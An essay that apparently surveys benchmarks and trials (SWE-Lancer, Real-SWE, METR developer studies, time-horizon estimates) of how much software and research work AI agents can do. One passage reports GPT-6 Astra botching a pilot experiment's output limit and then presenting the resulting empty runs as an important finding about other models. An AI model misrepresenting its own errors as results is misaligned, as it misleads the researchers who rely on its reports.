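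Brand and Burnham also point out that real freelance projects come with little context. By that reasoning, SWE-Lancer's narrowness is fairly realistic for a test of freelance repairs, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the score to judge whether AI could do an employee's job.

### Tests on a company's own work

Epoch AI has also tested current models on tasks its own employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The agents had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers graded their output against the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

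A score of 65% does not mean that the models finished 65% of the tasks. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every piece of the models' work if a person had submitted it. Under SWE-Lancer's all-or-nothing rule, the work would have earned nothing, even though some of it might have been useful as a draft.

A small error of judgement can ruin otherwise competent work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. In another task, Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a chart, despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the tasks were more clearly defined.

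The 65% score understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because the researchers removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually gets right in one try and that Epoch now partly automates. If the researchers keep removing tasks once AI can do them, the score could stay at 65% while staff hand over more of their work to AI.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) comes closer to an employed programmer's work. The company built its tasks from private code licensed from other businesses, and some tasks also involve tools such as Slack and email. In one task, the agent must fix a billing system that sends invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a quote from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the program must report the problem and still issue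 the invoice.

Fable 5.1 had the best result on Real-SWE, with 38.8% of its runs successful, and GPT-6 Astra was second with 33.8%. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex had solved 81.4% of SWE-Lancer's public coding tasks. The lower scores on Real-SWE may be due to bigger jobs rather than private code. Specific Labs requires that the agent be able to find everything the grader checks in the instructions or the supplied code and tools. The tasks are therefore still self-contained, and the agents failed most of them even though they could look up the company's rules.

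Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Each model tried each task eight times, so a score of 38.8% means 31 successes in 80 runs, and Astra had 27. Repeated runs show how consistently a model solves those tasks but give little evidence of how it would do on others. If all eight runs on each task had the same outcome, the standard error of either score would be about 15 percentage points. Specific Labs is also a vendor reporting on its own benchmark, and outsiders can't inspect the private code.

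### Whether developers get more done

Trials with working developers include much of what these tests omit, because people use AI on projects they already maintain. METR (2026) has run two such trials, in which developers listed the tasks they planned to do and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. The first trial had 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks. The second had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, about their own gains from AI.

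| Period | People | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 developers in the first trial | Tasks took 19% longer (range 2% to 39% longer) |
| From August 2025 | Ten of the same developers | Tasks took 18% less time (range 38% less to 9% more) |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | Tasks took 4% less time (range 15% less to 9% more) |
| February to April 2026 | 349 survey respondents | Median of 3 times the speed and 1.4 to 2 times the value |

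The ranges are confidence intervals. In the first trial, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down. Their knowledge of their projects may partly explain the slowdown, since a person who already knows where a fault is gains little from a tool that has to search for it.

METR considers the second trial's results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the most enthusiastic AI users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they didn't submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, but can't say by how much.

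The survey has the opposite weakness, because people overestimate their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest increases in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident both had exaggerated.

The gap between how much AI speeds up work and how much value it adds also affects dollar totals. METR gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but isn't important to their project. If a freelancer would have charged $500 for the dashboard, counting it as $500 of work overstates its worth to a team that would never have paid that much.

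### Time horizons and everyday work

A model's time horizon is METR's name for the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers estimate the human time for each task and fit a curve that predicts an agent's success from it:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* ln *t* − *a*))

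Here *t* is the human time, *a* is higher for more capable agents, and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when *t* = e^(*a*/*b*), which is the time horizon.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months. The growth rate is more certain than the exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The same errors changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere from about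 four to 23 hours.

Agents do worse on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons inside AI companies also seem much shorter. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on this work is probably only a few hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's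 internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the gaps shrink to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

Naam's benchmark figures are converted from another index, not measured by METR, and the 80% standard makes the gap look larger. In the formula above, the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 4^(1/*b*). It is a quarter as long if *b* is 1, and one thirty-second as long if *b* is 0.4, where success depends less on length. And if one real task in five is impossible because the agent lacks a password or a fact that nobody wrote down, no agent can reach 80% at any length. Those failures matter to an employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but they don't show that the agent can't do long tasks.

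### When longer work is not harder

The Center for AI Safety tried the same kind of analysis on the Remote Labor Index and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. In the formula, *b* would be zero or negative, so the models have no meaningful time horizon on this work. AI still can't do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but it finishes in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

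Prices in the index rise with hours, so a $2,000 project may be no harder for AI than a $200 one, yet it counts ten times as much toward the earned share. That weighting makes sense for measuring how much paid work AI can do, but it undermines the argument that dollars account for difficulty better than a count of tasks.

The flat line may partly come from the mix of projects. Suppose an agent completes 30% of short web projects and 20% of long ones, but only 5% of short music projects and no long ones. If music makes up 80 of 100 short projects and 20 of 100 long ones, and the rest are web projects, the agent completes 10% of all short projects and 16% of all long ones, even though long projects are harder in both fields. The best model has only 38 successes in the index, too few to check each field separately for this effect.

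The Center for AI Safety accepts that longer coding tasks are harder for AI, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the relationship is uneven. Across 228 software tasks and 26 AI models, difficulty barely changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily with length outside that range. At $54 an hour, the rate from GDPval's public tasks, a three-minute job is worth $2.70, a 30-minute job $27 and a five-hour job $270. The value rises tenfold each time, but only the increase from 30 minutes to five hours makes the job much harder for AI.

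Neither hours nor price reliably measures difficulty across different kinds of work. They are more useful within coding, especially for jobs that take well over half an hour.

### The case that agents will learn the rest

As of late 2026, there are reasons to think this list of omissions will soon be out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories. An agent that can read every old issue, design document and chat message may also learn a company's habits faster than a new employee could.

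Agents sometimes do better at work that bounties leave out than at complex coding. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Monitoring a running system is operations work, which rarely earns a bounty.

Faster typing alone does not easily explain how much code Anthropic's staff now produce. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose they once split a 40-hour week like the developer above, with 12 hours of coding and 28 of other work. If they now produce eight times as much code in 40 hours, what used to be a week's worth takes five hours. The other work that went with it must therefore have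 fallen from 28 hours to at most five, a drop of more than 80%. Either AI now does much of that work, people do less of it, or the new code is longer or less important.

Kwa assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and concludes coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. The assumption matters a lot because agents sometimes copy code they could have reused, and the copies count as output.

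Google's evidence is more mixed. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) said that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements can be true, since a developer who steers ten agents still takes part in every change. But the 88% figure measures how people work, whereas Kavukcuoglu was giving his own judgement about causes and has a product to promote.

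Scores on paid repairs may also rise faster than ability at the rest of the job. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train a model on such tasks by rewarding it automatically for each correct result. They can do this for a bug fix with a browser test, but not for a decision about which product to build. An old ratio between repair scores and ability at the rest of the job could therefore mislead.

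### Which omissions a better test could fix

Many of these gaps look temporary. Researchers can give agents the screenshots and earlier comments that were left out of SWE-Lancer. Real-SWE already adds private code and business tools, and agents in SWE-Clar had to clarify a client's incomplete request before building anything. Researchers could test operations work by breaking a copy of a running system and measuring how long the agent takes to restore it.

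Paid-task benchmarks could also test whether an agent can build on its own code. SWE-Lancer restores the app to an earlier state for each repair, so the agent never has to work with its previous changes. A tougher test would have it add 20 features to the same copy one after another, so that shortcuts in the third might break the fifteenth. Such a test is possible, though it would cost more to run and an early mistake could spoil every later result.

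Such a test would be harder to price. Expensify sets a separate bounty for each repair and pays soon after release, so the price can't reflect whether the code is easy to change two years later. Researchers would have to estimate the value of that themselves, as GDPval estimated the value of its tasks from hours and wages.

Every bounty begins after someone has decided that the work is worth paying for. A benchmark built from completed bounties also omits the features that developers talked clients out of. Researchers could include bad requests and reward agents for turning them down, but they would need to know in advance which requests were bad, and people in a real company may argue for years about whether a feature was a mistake.
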